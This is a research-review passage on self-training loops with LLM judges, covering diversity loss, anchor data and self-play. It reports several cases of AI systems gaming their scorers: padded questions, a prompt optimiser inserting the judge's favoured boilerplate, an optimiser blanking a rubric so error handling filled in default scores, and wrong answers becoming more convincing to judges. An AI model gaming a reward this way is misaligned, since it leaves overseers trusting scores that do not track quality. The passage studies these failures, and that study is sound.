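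A further theorem shows that if some of the starting pool has the highest reward, the loop's distribution converges to those top examples alone, in their original proportions. Differences that do not affect the reward therefore survive. For example, if ten topics all contain examples with exactly the top reward, the topics keep their relative shares among those examples.

Exact ties are unlikely when scores are fine-grained. Suppose two types have rewards of 1.00 and 0.99. After ten rounds their shares are still 52.5% and 47.5%, but in the limit the better type's share goes to 100%. Lowering its reward by 0.02, an error too small to notice, would make the other type's share go to 100% instead. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that this sensitivity is general. When a loop trains only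 on its own selected outputs, small bounded changes in the reward can lead to very different results.

When they replace the single judge with raters who disagree and make random errors, the loop still converges, but to the examples with the highest utility averaged over the raters. Combining differing opinions into one selection rule is therefore not enough to preserve diversity. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes alternating between conflicting rewards instead.

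### Better images, fewer kinds of image

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on neural networks, which learn a distribution only approximately. They first trained a small diffusion model, a type of model often used to generate images, on points from eight clusters. The reward was highest within a fixed distance of one cluster's centre. After five rounds of retraining on the winners of pairwise comparisons, the model had collapsed onto that cluster.

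The next experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, a generator produced 50,000 images and the selection rule kept 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that the image showed an aeroplane, planes unsurprisingly came to dominate the output within ten rounds.

A second reward, the classifier's confidence in its top prediction, is more relevant to LLM judges. Its definition did not single out any class, but the class shares still became more and more uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A judge that scores clarity could have the same effect on a pool of problems if some topics are easier to write about clearly.

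Precision, which measures how realistic individual images are, rose in these experiments, so anyone checking the images one at a time would have seen improvement. But a measure that compares the whole set of generated images with the real set got much worse, which Ferbach and colleagues attribute mostly to the uneven class shares. The main plots each show a single run because of the computing required, but three runs of the confidence experiment gave similar curves.

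### Takeover and premature convergence

Researchers in evolutionary computation studied the same problem long before language models. Their standard measure of selection pressure is takeover time, and a shorter time means stronger selection. *On the Influence of Selection Operators on Performances in Cellular Genetic Algorithms* (2008) defines takeover time as the time the best solution takes to fill the population when selection is the only process acting on it.

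Tournament selection, a common rule, draws a group at random and makes the best member a parent, and larger groups impose stronger selection, as *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) explains. Suppose a pool of 512 examples contains a single best one. Another example wins only if the group contains no copy of the best one, so with groups of size s, each round raises the other examples' combined share of the pool to the power s. Ignoring chance, copies of the best example fill the pool in 12 rounds with pairs and in four rounds with groups of ten.

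The choice rule in Ferbach and colleagues' model selects less strongly than a tournament, because a worse example can still win. In the four-type example, the best type would need about 32 rounds to fill a pool of 512, even though it starts with a quarter of the pool and the groups are large. A judge that always keeps the top-scoring example behaves more like a tournament, so the percentages in the table may understate how quickly such a loop loses diversity.

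Random errors in the score can slow the takeover of the pool by top-scoring examples. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) reports Hancock's argument that noise lowers selection pressure. Averaging several scores for each example makes the judge more reliable, but when selection keeps the top scorers, it can also make the pool uniform sooner.

Fast takeover is harmful when the best example in the pool is not the best one possible. *Tournament versus Fitness Uniform Selection*, by Legg, Hutter and Kumar, describes how selection that is too strong can make a search lose its diversity and get stuck at a local optimum, a solution better than its near neighbours but worse than others further away. This is called premature convergence. But if selection is too weak, progress is slow.

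Suppose a pool contains a neat but limited way of posing graph problems and a clumsy way that could lead to much better ones after a few rewrites. The judge correctly scores the neat version higher, so selection may remove the clumsy one before those rewrites happen.

### Loss by chance

A pool can also lose diversity without any selection. Suppose all examples have the same score and each new generation consists of N examples copied at random from the last. By chance, some examples are copied several times, while others are not copied at all and disappear from the pool. Population geneticists call this genetic drift, and the model of repeated random copying is the Wright-Fisher model.

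Geneticists measure diversity as the probability that two random draws from the pool are of different types. For four equally common types, this is 0.75. Two draws from the new generation hit the very same example with probability 1/N, in which case they must match. Otherwise they come from two independent copyings and differ with the old probability. Hence

expected new diversity = old diversity × (1 − 1/N).

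Diversity therefore halves in about 0.69 × N generations, so chance reduces it slowly in large populations. *Population genetics* (2024) gives an example in which halving takes 1.38 million generations, or 28 million years.

In the four-type example, ten generations of random copying in a pool of 1,000 with no differences in score reduce expected diversity from 0.75 to 0.743. Ten rounds of selection reduce it to 0.22. Doubling the pool would halve the loss from random copying but would not reduce the loss from selection, which depends on differences in score.

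Chance also differs from selection in what it removes. An example with a single copy in a large pool has a 37% chance of leaving no copies in the next generation, however good it is, so rare content is the most vulnerable. Which of several equally common types survives is random, so repeated runs will end with different types, while selection by a fixed judge keeps producing the same one. Running a loop several times from the same seed examples can therefore help a developer tell whether chance or selection is reducing diversity.

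### Model collapse without a judge

The best-known work on model collapse concerns loops with no judge. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish three sources of error: finite samples, which they regard as the main one, models that cannot represent the true distribution, and imperfect training. They show that with a finite set of types and a perfect learner, repeated sampling eventually leaves only one type. Each type's chance of surviving equals its original share, so diversity is lost by chance, regardless of quality.

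They also ran the loop with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, then gave it each block of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) from the training set and had it write the next 64. They fine-tuned the next model on this output, which was the same size as the original dataset. Later models could still do some of the task but predicted real text less well. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

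Most of the generated text drifted towards sequences that were likely under the first model, but a growing minority was text that the first model would almost never have generated. Selection alone cannot create such text, because it only changes the proportions of text already in the pool. The unlikely text must come from learning errors that accumulate over the generations.

The experiment involved selection as well as chance. Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so selects text using the model's own probabilities as the score.

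Another experiment suggests how powerful such hidden selection can be. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained a model with about 10.6 million parameters on 10,000 logic expressions that all evaluate to true, such as "not ( True and False )". They trained each later model from scratch on 10,000 expressions from its predecessor. The share of true expressions fell by about 20% in the first generation, then rose to 100% by the sixth. Diversity fell throughout, and by generation 39 the model produced only one expression.

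The loop amplified whichever kind of expression was in the majority, true or false, rather than improving the model's logic and losing variety as a side effect. When Briesch and colleagues started with only false expressions, the loop moved towards 100% false. From an equal mixture, two of five runs moved towards true expressions, one moved towards false, and two stayed balanced for the ten generations tested. Those differences look like chance.

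Chance cannot explain the speed of the collapse, though. Random copying in a pool of 10,000 would remove only about 0.4% of expected diversity in 39 generations. The sampling temperature of 0.8 probably contributed, because a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier, and this effect compounds as each generation learns from the last one's output. This casts doubt on the interpretation in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) that drift alone accounts for diversity loss in language models.

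How quickly a generator loses diversity depends partly on the network. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares trained networks with the exact Wright-Fisher model, which predicts how quickly diversity is lost by chance alone. Two sequence generators collapsed more slowly than the model predicts because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. An image generator collapsed faster because it concentrated on its most common outputs, and it went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. A loop with an LLM judge may therefore lose diversity through the judge's choices, finite samples, and the generator's tendency to concentrate on common outputs, all at the same time.

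### What real data guarantees

Developers can add anchor data to each round, meaning examples that people made or checked independently of the loop. Let α be the share of anchor data in each training set. The update becomes

new share = α × (share in the anchor data) + (1 − α) × (share after selection).

Drawing a fixed fraction α of the training set from anchor data guarantees a minimum share for every type in that data. If a type makes up 25% of the anchor data and α is 10%, it will make up at least 2.5% of the training set, however low the judge scores it.

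For the four-type example with equal shares in the anchor data, the loop settles at the following points:

| Anchor data per round | Reward 1.0 | Reward 0.8 | Reward 0.5 | Reward 0 | Average reward | Effective number of types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 78% | 12% | 6% | 4% | 0.91 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 36% | 27% | 21% | 16% | 0.68 | 3.8 |

With 10% anchor data, the loop settles about where the pure loop was after five rounds, but the least-favoured type keeps 4% instead of 0.5%. The anchor data also lowers the average reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove that a mixed loop starting from the anchor distribution still improves on that distribution's average exp(r), so anchor data limits the benefit of selection but doesn't eliminate it.

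They also prove a limit on how far the generator can move from the anchor distribution. If λ is the ratio of synthetic to anchor data and λ is less than 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the anchor distribution never exceeds

−log(1 − λ(K − 1)).

With pairs and one synthetic example for every two real ones, the limit is log 2, or about 0.69. The condition is demanding, because with groups of K the share of real data must exceed 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for pairs, 75% for groups of four and 90% for groups of ten. Zhao and colleagues derive the same threshold in a different way. Above it, the loop approaches a single stable distribution from any starting point, and small changes in the reward have only small effects.

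The loop can avoid collapse even with less real data than the threshold requires. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Ferbach and colleagues kept one image in 20. If each was the winner of a group of 20, the guarantee would need more than 95% real data. Yet with two thirds real data, the class shares stayed roughly even while the average reward rose and levelled off. Their eight-cluster generator also kept all its clusters with half real data. For very large groups, Zhao and colleagues show convergence near the limit under different conditions, which do not require such a high share of real data.

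How much real data a loop needs depends on what causes the loss of diversity. Gilestro shows that when chance is the only cause, diversity depends on the number of real examples rather than their share of the data. When m real examples join a much larger synthetic sample in each generation, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the real data. One real example per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity, and ten preserve 95%.

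This result does not carry over to selection. With only ten real examples in a generation of 1.5 million, the minimum share of each type is almost zero, and a judge that favours one type will push the others down to that minimum. The update formula shows that protection against selection depends on the share of anchor data.

Even when items are lost only by chance, an overall diversity figure can hide the loss of particular rare items. If an item appears once in 10,000 real examples, adding 10,000 random real examples per generation gives a 63% chance of including it in each generation. The real data also has to cover the topics a developer wants to protect. In Gilestro's simulation with ten topics, concentrating the real data on one topic saved about half of that topic's rare items, compared with 7% when the same amount was spread across all ten.

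Real data helped in experiments with language models, but the results differ on whether it is enough. Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation and saw only minor degradation. When Briesch and colleagues let the dataset grow and made 25% of each addition fresh real data, diversity fell by about 11% over 50 generations, compared with 36% with no fresh data. They expect diversity to reach zero eventually in every version. That seems too pessimistic when fresh data remains a constant share of the additions, because a model that fits its training data reasonably well would keep producing some of the variety in the fresh data.

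### Real data does not correct a bad judge

Anchor data pulls the generator towards the anchor distribution, which may not be the one the developer wants. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied a loop in which a competitor pays some users to choose bad outputs. The honest users' choices raise the average of exp(r) in proportion to its variance, as before. The effect of the hostile choices depends on the covariance between the honest and hostile values of exp(r). Quality still rises if the covariance is positive, but improvement is no longer guaranteed if it is negative.

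One experiment used CIFAR-10 with a made-up preference ranking of the ten classes, planes first. In every round, the generator produced 50,000 images and a reward model trained on users' comparisons selected 25,000. With honest comparisons, the generator's output shifted towards planes. When an attacker reversed 20% of the comparisons, chosen by an algorithm to do the most damage, the output shifted towards the least-preferred classes instead. Reversing a random 20% did much less harm, although the results varied between runs. The images showed no marked loss of quality, so looking at them individually would not have exposed the attack.

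Mixing in real photographs brought the class shares closer to those of the real dataset but did not restore the users' preference for planes. Wei and Zhang conclude that a limited amount of real data does not defend against this kind of attack.

An LLM judge that tends to score worse answers higher creates the same negative covariance, even without an attacker. Adding human-written examples would restore missing topics and dilute the bad answers, but the judge would keep approving more bad answers for the rest of the training set.

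### Where real loops depart from the model

The theorems about curated loops assume exact retraining, meaning that the generator can represent any distribution, trains on unlimited samples and finds the best possible fit. Real learners can depart from this in either direction, as Gilestro's networks did, so the four-type table may overstate or understate how quickly diversity is lost. Most LLM loops run for only a few rounds. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* produced three versions and *Genetic Instruct* ran for five generations, so the early rows of the table are more relevant to them than the eventual limit.

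The model also assumes a fixed reward. This assumption fits a judge that sees one example at a time, because it gives the same score to the first graph problem and the ten-thousandth. A self-rewarding language model's scores, however, change as it trains. If they become higher for what it has just learned to write, the loop may narrow faster than the fixed-reward model predicts. A score that rises when a type becomes rare would slow the narrowing.

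For evolving pools, the most important assumption is that no new variation appears. With mutation and crossover, as in *Genetic Instruct*, an example can differ in type from its parent. Suppose 10% of new examples switch to one of the four types at random. The update is then the same as with 10% anchor data, and the shares settle at 78%, 12%, 6% and 4%. But a language model's rewrites are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If the model mostly writes a few familiar kinds of problem, mutation and crossover will do little to keep the types it seldom writes in the pool.

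New variation can also produce examples better than any in the starting pool, which the convergence theorem rules out when there is no new variation. An evolving pool is meant to find such examples, but each one starts another takeover. If a new type with a reward of 1.5 appeared in the four-type pool, its ratio to the previous best type would grow by a factor of 1.65 per round. Starting from one example in 10,000, it would make up more than half the pool within about 20 rounds.

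## Do generated questions and prompts come to exploit their scorer?

An evolving pool changes which examples the generator sees, but the generator isn't trained on the scores. In challenger-solver self-play, by contrast, a challenger model writes questions for a solver model, and reinforcement learning makes the challenger more likely to write the kinds of questions that score well. Its questions can adapt to the scorer quickly, so these loops are a good place to look for exploitation.

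### A reward for questions answered half the time

The usual target is a question that the solver answers correctly about half the time. If it always succeeds or always fails, its attempts all earn the same reward, and reinforcement learning has nothing to work with. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a loop around this target without using any human-written questions. Both models begin as copies of the same base model. The solver answers each new maths question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If p is the share of the ten answers that match the label, the challenger's reward is

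max(0, 1 − 2|p − 1/2| − repetition penalty).

Before the penalty, a question earns 1 if five answers match, 0.6 if three or seven match, and 0 if ten match. To calculate the penalty, a program groups the questions in a batch by similar wording, and each question loses its group's share of the batch. For example, a question loses 0.2 if its group contains 20 of the 100 questions in the batch.

The updated challenger then writes 8,000 questions. The solver trains on those with three to seven matching answers, earning a reward for giving the majority answer, and the cycle starts again. Three rounds raised the average maths score of a 4-billion-parameter model by about 6.5 points. A year later, *Learning What to Practice* (2026) uses the same reward and penalty.

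The score in this loop measures only how often the solver's answers agree with each other. The loop has no judge, and nothing in it checks whether an answer is correct.

### Shortcuts the reward leaves open

An ambiguous question can reach p = 1/2 without being useful. Suppose the challenger asks how many whole numbers there are between 1 and 10. The solver answers 10 if it counts the end points and 8 if it leaves them out. If its ten answers split evenly, the question earns the maximum reward, passes the filter and enters the training set with one of the two answers as its label. The solver then learns to prefer one reading of the question.

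A question can also score higher by being longer, even if no step is harder. Suppose the solver gets each step of routine arithmetic right 95% of the time, and its wrong answers rarely match one another. A one-step question scores 0.1 on average. The solver gets a chain of 13 such steps right 51% of the time, which is almost exactly the target.

The reward is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong. If five answers share a mistake and four are correct, the question earns the maximum reward and the mistake becomes the label. The target itself makes bad labels more likely, because unanimous answers are usually more reliable and the reward steers the challenger away from questions that produce them.

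The repetition penalty also has gaps. It relies on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, so it can miss questions that repeat the same mathematics in different words. A hundred percentage problems about different shops and prices can each count as unique and lose only 0.01. The program also compares questions only within a batch, so the challenger can write much the same batch next time without being penalised for the repetition. The penalty still helps, as the average maths score fell from 49.1 to 45.8 when Huang and colleagues removed it.

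### Harder questions, worse labels

Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions after each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The solver from the first round scored 59% on the first set and 47% on the third, so the questions had become harder. But the accuracy of the majority-vote labels fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. In a second check, which used Gemini's answers as the reference, accuracy fell more steeply, from 71.0% in the first round to 42.2% in the fourth.

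The solver eventually got worse as well. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds and dropped sharply in the fourth, while the 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first. Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because the small model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the larger one was still improving at 48.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that lost diversity or amplified biases may also be responsible.

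They also tried using a single model with shared parameters for both roles. In the first round, 63.4% of its labels were correct, compared with 71.0% for separate models, and its performance declined after that. They attribute this to models being overconfident about questions they wrote themselves. This is another reason to separate the generator from the scorer, although separate copies of the same base model are hardly independent.

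### Less varied and longer questions

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, tracked how R-Zero's questions changed during training. They used three measures:

- diversity, based on the variety of two-word sequences in the questions;
- length in words;
- difficulty, the share of questions that Qwen3-8B-Base got wrong when Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the correct answers.

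Diversity fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It rose again only as the questions became much longer. Longer texts contain more distinct pairs of words, so Yu and colleagues treat the recovery as an artefact of length. They also attribute the rise in difficulty over training mainly to the extra length, not to deeper reasoning.

They call this reward hacking, with the challenger using wordiness to make its questions seem harder or more varied. That explanation is plausible because the reward rises when the solver's answers disagree, whatever the cause, and padding can reduce the overlap in wording that the penalty measures. But the curves alone don't prove it, because harder problems often need longer statements. The difficulty measure can't distinguish padding from real difficulty either, since Qwen would tend to get ambiguous questions wrong as well as deep ones. A stronger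 test would cut the padding from the long questions and ask the solver again. If its answers then agreed, the padding must have caused the disagreement that was rewarded.

### What a little human data changed

Yu and colleagues' own method, R-Few, keeps R-Zero's reward and adds anchor data. They took 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web, which comes to about 2,300 or 11,600 examples. Each time the challenger writes a question, its prompt contains between zero and five of these. The solver trains on the anchors alongside the synthetic questions. (The paper also describes a reward for resembling the anchors, but this term is missing from both the formula and the pseudo-code.)

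With R-Few, diversity and length stayed stable while difficulty still rose. Yu and colleagues plot only one R-Few curve for each measure and don't say how much anchor data it used, so the plots can't show whether 1% is enough. They do report benchmark results separately for the two amounts. The table gives averages over nine tests of maths and general reasoning.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
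|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human data | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

For the larger model, R-Few with 5% of the human data beats R-Zero by an average of 3.0 points across nine tests and slightly outperforms a model trained on all the human data. More than half of that gain comes from two tests, AMC (competition maths) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). R-Zero still improved on the base model by 3.8 points even though its questions became longer and less varied, so a loop can exploit its scorer and still produce useful training data for a while.

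It is unclear how much of R-Few's advantage comes from the anchors, because the method also gives the challenger a warm-up on the required format and selects questions of medium difficulty from both sources for the solver. Removing either the warm-up or this selection lowers the 8B model's maths average from 71.0 to 69.1. That is still above R-Zero's 67.6, so neither change accounts for the whole gain. But no reported variant removes the anchors while keeping both changes.

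When Yu and colleagues drew anchors from a single subject, the trained model usually improved most in that subject. Anchors can therefore steer a loop as well as stabilise it, and a narrow set could shift the generated questions towards its own topics.

### What carries over to an LLM judge

Some of R-Zero's shortcuts depend on its unusual scorer, which uses self-agreement and so rewards ambiguous questions. A judge that rates questions for clarity would probably mark those down. But it would have other weaknesses, such as a bias toward a confident tone or tidy formatting, and a challenger could learn to exploit those instead.

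The loss of diversity in R-Zero applies more directly to an LLM judge, since both scorers score questions one at a time. In R-Zero, the repetition penalty and the solver's progress limit this loss. As the solver learns to give the majority answer to one kind of question, p rises above 1/2 and the reward falls, which encourages the challenger to find a new kind. A fixed judge provides no such incentive, so a loop that uses one could lose more diversity than R-Zero did.

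### When a model scores the answers

Self-play loops can score answers to maths questions by vote, but they need another scorer for open-ended tasks such as giving advice or writing stories. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one copy of Llama 3.2 3B play both challenger and solver. A reward model scored the solver's answers, and the challenger received a higher reward when those scores were low.

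Impossible requests are an easy way to earn that reward. One published example, from iteration 1,000 of training, is a request for a functional submarine that can dive to 100 metres with only a 12-litre scuba tank. Another, from iteration 1,500, is a request for a new programming language that compiles and runs, in under 1,000 characters. The solver tried to answer both. Its submarine design put the water pressure at 100 metres at about 1,000 times that at sea level, but the true figure is about 11 times. These are only illustrations, but they show why a low score can be due more to the request than to the solver's weaknesses.

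Some runs degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver began answering most requests in Python, whether or not code was useful. The solver's answers exploited the scorer here, and the questions only gave them the opportunity. The same reward model's scores rose during training without a matching improvement on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark on which GPT-4o picked the winners.

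Kuba and colleagues remedied this by adding an LLM judge. The original Llama scored each request and answer together out of 7, and this score was added to both roles' usual rewards. One point was for a clear, specific and well-structured request, and another was for an answer whose form and style the user would probably like. They found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. One experiment started from a model already trained on existing instructions, which won 40.9% of comparisons against the original Llama. Self-play raised this win rate to 43.1% with the judge and lowered it to 40.0% without the judge.

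The judge may also have influenced the requests. Performance got worse on Koala, a set of typical requests from chatbot users, and Kuba and colleagues think this is because their method favours structured, orderly requests. They call for more diverse requests in future work. This case is probably the closest example of a judge's preferences shaping a set of generated questions, but they infer the effect from one weak result and report no measure of style or diversity over time.

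*J-Zero* has a similar challenger, which gets a higher reward when a reward model gives the solver's answers low scores. It also uses R-Zero's repetition penalty. In a second selection step, the solver answers each candidate task several times, and the tasks whose answers vary most in score enter the training set. This is meant to find tasks on which the solver sometimes does well, but scoring errors can produce the same variation. Suppose the answers to one task differ in quality with a spread of 0.2 and the scorer rates them exactly, while the answers to another are all equally good but the scorer's errors have a spread of 0.3. The rule ranks the second task higher, although the solver can learn only the scorer's mistakes from it.

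*J-Zero* keeps retraining its judge and reports improvement through at least ten iterations, compared with two for rival methods. It attributes the limits of a fixed judge to the solver eventually producing answers the judge can't tell apart, which leaves no training signal. In exploitation, the signal remains strong but favors the wrong answers. Either problem could cause a plateau in true quality, but a judge score that kept rising during the plateau would suggest exploitation.

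### Selecting the prompt that writes the data

A loop can also evolve the prompt that produces the examples, as Zeng and colleagues did in Auto Evol-Instruct. They chose which version of the prompt to keep using keyword rules that infer failures from a model's replies to the rewritten instructions. A reply that begins with "Understood" or "Thank you" and ends with a question mark suggests that the instruction is no harder than before. One that begins with "Sure" and ends with a question mark suggests that the instruction lacks necessary detail, and one that contains "please provide" suggests that the rewrite dropped something important.

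None of these rules detects a contradictory problem that a model answers confidently. When Zeng and colleagues had a model examine rewrites of 200 school maths problems, it found contradictions with the original, irrelevant details and unrealistic calculations. The model that revised the prompt could use such feedback, but the rules for choosing between versions didn't include it.

Accuracy on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, rose as Zeng and colleagues optimised the prompt for longer, then fell quickly after 12 steps. They suspect that the prompt had accumulated superfluous material. The same curve could appear if the optimised prompt avoided the telltale phrases without producing better problems, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Selecting among nine candidates at each step instead of one raised accuracy from 62.7% to 65.0%.

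Their data also became more varied by one measure. A tagging model assigned an average of 1.39 unique tags per problem in the original maths set and 2.2 after rewriting, and the counts rose for chat and code too. This is some evidence that evolving instructions doesn't have to make them less varied, at least over a few rounds. The evidence is limited because a longer or more complex instruction may attract more tags even if the set covers the same ground.

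### A prompt full of the judge's favourite words

The clearest case with a real LLM judge comes from commercial document review. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running loops in which one model rewrites the prompt of a second model that checks contracts for problems. The loop keeps a new prompt if the pass rate on a set of cases doesn't fall. In the compliance work, the second model flags a faulty clause and explains the fault, and an LLM judge decides whether the explanation matches a human reviewer's.

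This judge gave a lot of weight to particular standard terms. In one case the agent flagged the right clause for a valid reason, but the judge failed it because an expected phrase was missing. The optimiser was given no hint of this weakness, but it rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate containing those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

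Some of the new passes may have been deserved, since the judge had been failing sound explanations over their wording. In that case, the original 23.1% pass rate was too low, and the optimiser partly corrected for the judge's errors. But a developer watching the pass rate would have thought the agent had become more than three times as good at explaining faults. The size of the jump is also uncertain, because the compliance suites had only 9 to 19 cases each.

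Testing on new cases doesn't necessarily reveal this kind of trick. On the largest suite, of 100 contract cases, one round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases (nine more passes) and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases (two more). Wahi takes the similar gains as evidence that the improvement generalises. They do suggest that the gain didn't come from memorising the training cases, but an LLM judge marked both sets, and a phrase that raises the judge's marks will work on new contracts too.

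Having a second model review each new prompt offers limited protection. In about 50 iterations, automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these were prompts that the reviewing model had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. A model that only reads a prompt can't be sure how another model will behave when following it.

### Tuning the judge against people

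Wahi used a similar loop to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. An optimiser rewrote the judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable to the scoring program, so it silently filled in a 3 for every rating. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the broken prompt. The prompt exploited the error-handling code, which nobody had thought of as part of the scorer.

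A later judge exactly matched human ratings on 12 of the 15 code directories used to tune it (80%), but on only 28 of the full suite of 54 (51.9%). If the 28 matches include those 12, the judge matched the human ratings on only 16 of the other 39 directories (41%). The gap reflects the different samples rather than a decline over time, and it shows that a judge tuned on a few examples can look much more reliable than it is.

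Senior engineers, however, had scored only the 15 tuning directories. The reference scores for the other 39 came from a model that Wahi had tuned to imitate the engineers. Some of the gap may therefore come from that model's errors rather than from overfitting, and the true agreement with people on those 39 directories is unknown.

Four rounds of revisions to the judge's instructions, which added stricter definitions, caps on scores and extra checks, lowered agreement on the full suite from 46.3% to 42.6%. Wahi then had the judge give its reasons before its score, changing nothing else, and agreement rose to 51.9%. This gain is five directories out of 54, from single runs with one family of models, so it needs replication.

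### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests the full prediction for an evolving pool. Yu and colleagues measured diversity in a loop without a judge. Wahi's loops had a judge but evolved one prompt at a time, so there was no pool whose diversity could fall. Language Self-Play comes closest because an LLM judge scores newly written requests, but it has only indirect evidence that the requests became less varied.

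Researchers could test this directly by tracking a pool like the one in *Genetic Instruct* for ten or more generations, with the same judge and generator. At each generation, they would run the accepted code against tests that the judge never sees and count the kinds of problem left in the pool. They would also need a control pool in which a program accepts the same share of examples at random. Chance and the generator's biases would reduce diversity in both pools, so the difference between them would show how much the judge contributed.

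## Do selected answers become more correct or only more convincing?

If a judge accepts more answers after each round of training, the answers may have become more correct, or only more convincing to the judge. To find out which, a developer needs a check that doesn't influence the selection. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, added such a check to a self-rewarding loop that answered questions from GSM8K, where every correct answer is a single whole number.

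In each round, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. The same model then judged the answers without a reference solution, scoring them from 0 to 1 and accepting those that scored at least 0.5. Each training pair for DPO combined an accepted and a rejected answer to the same question. Separately, a program checked the model's answers to 1,319 test questions against the official answers. Neither the judge nor the training process had access to the results of this hidden check.

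Zhou wanted the model to make many mistakes, so the main experiment suppressed its reasoning by switching off its thinking mode and allowing it to return only a final answer and a trace of its working in a fixed format.

Averaged over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8% during training, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The judge was already far too lenient before training, so training accounts for just under a third of the final gap between acceptance and accuracy.

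The same model answers and judges, so the pass rate could have risen only because training made the judge more lenient. Zhou tested this by keeping the original model as a fixed judge. On 128 test questions, its false-positive rate still rose from 65% to 89%, although the number of wrong answers hardly changed. The rate rose from 44% to 93% with an 8-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 89% with a 14-billion-parameter one. So the wrong answers had become more convincing. Those that passed after training were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than those that passed before, so added length doesn't explain the change.

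### How large the gap can get

The judge-truth gap is the pass rate minus accuracy. A judge can pass an answer correctly or by mistake, so if FPR is its false-positive rate and FNR is its false-negative rate (the share of correct answers it rejects),

pass rate = accuracy × (1 − FNR) + (1 − accuracy) × FPR.

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

gap = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × FNR.

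Before training, accuracy was 0.209, the false-positive rate was 0.651 and the false-negative rate was about 0.036. The first term is therefore 0.515 and the second is 0.008, so the gap is 0.507.

The false-positive rate can't exceed 1, and the second term only reduces the gap, so the gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy. The starting accuracy gives a ceiling of 0.791, and the gap reached 0.735 in the loop. No experiment could violate the bound when the gap and accuracy come from the same round, because it then means only that the pass rate can't exceed 100%. Zhou calls the bound falsifiable, but the testable claim is that training leaves accuracy roughly where it started, so that the starting accuracy predicts how large the gap can become.

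A developer building a training set mainly needs to know what share of the accepted answers are correct. These figures imply that this share was 28% before training and about 21% afterwards. Keeping every answer would have given 20%, so by then the filter barely raised the share of correct answers.

### A control trained on the truth

To test whether the judge was responsible, Zhou repeated the training with the same data and algorithm but used the exact-match check to choose the preferred answers. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01. When the judge chose the answers, the pass rate rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat. DPO alone therefore doesn't inflate the pass rate.

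Even training on the truth in the control raised accuracy by only three percentage points, presumably because the model couldn't reason well enough to produce better answers. The main experiment therefore had little room for real improvement, and its flat accuracy is weak evidence that judge-trained models can't learn mathematics. The stronger result is that the judge's scores rose substantially while accuracy stayed flat.

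### Other judges accept the same mistakes

Wrong answers that exploit one judge might fail with another. Zhou had judges from other families, and larger judges from the same family, score the 4-billion-parameter model's answers from before and after training. None of these judges was used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted and its discrimination (the share of correct answers it accepted minus the share of wrong answers it accepted). The figures come from the run with the mildest effect.

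| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | Discrimination, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

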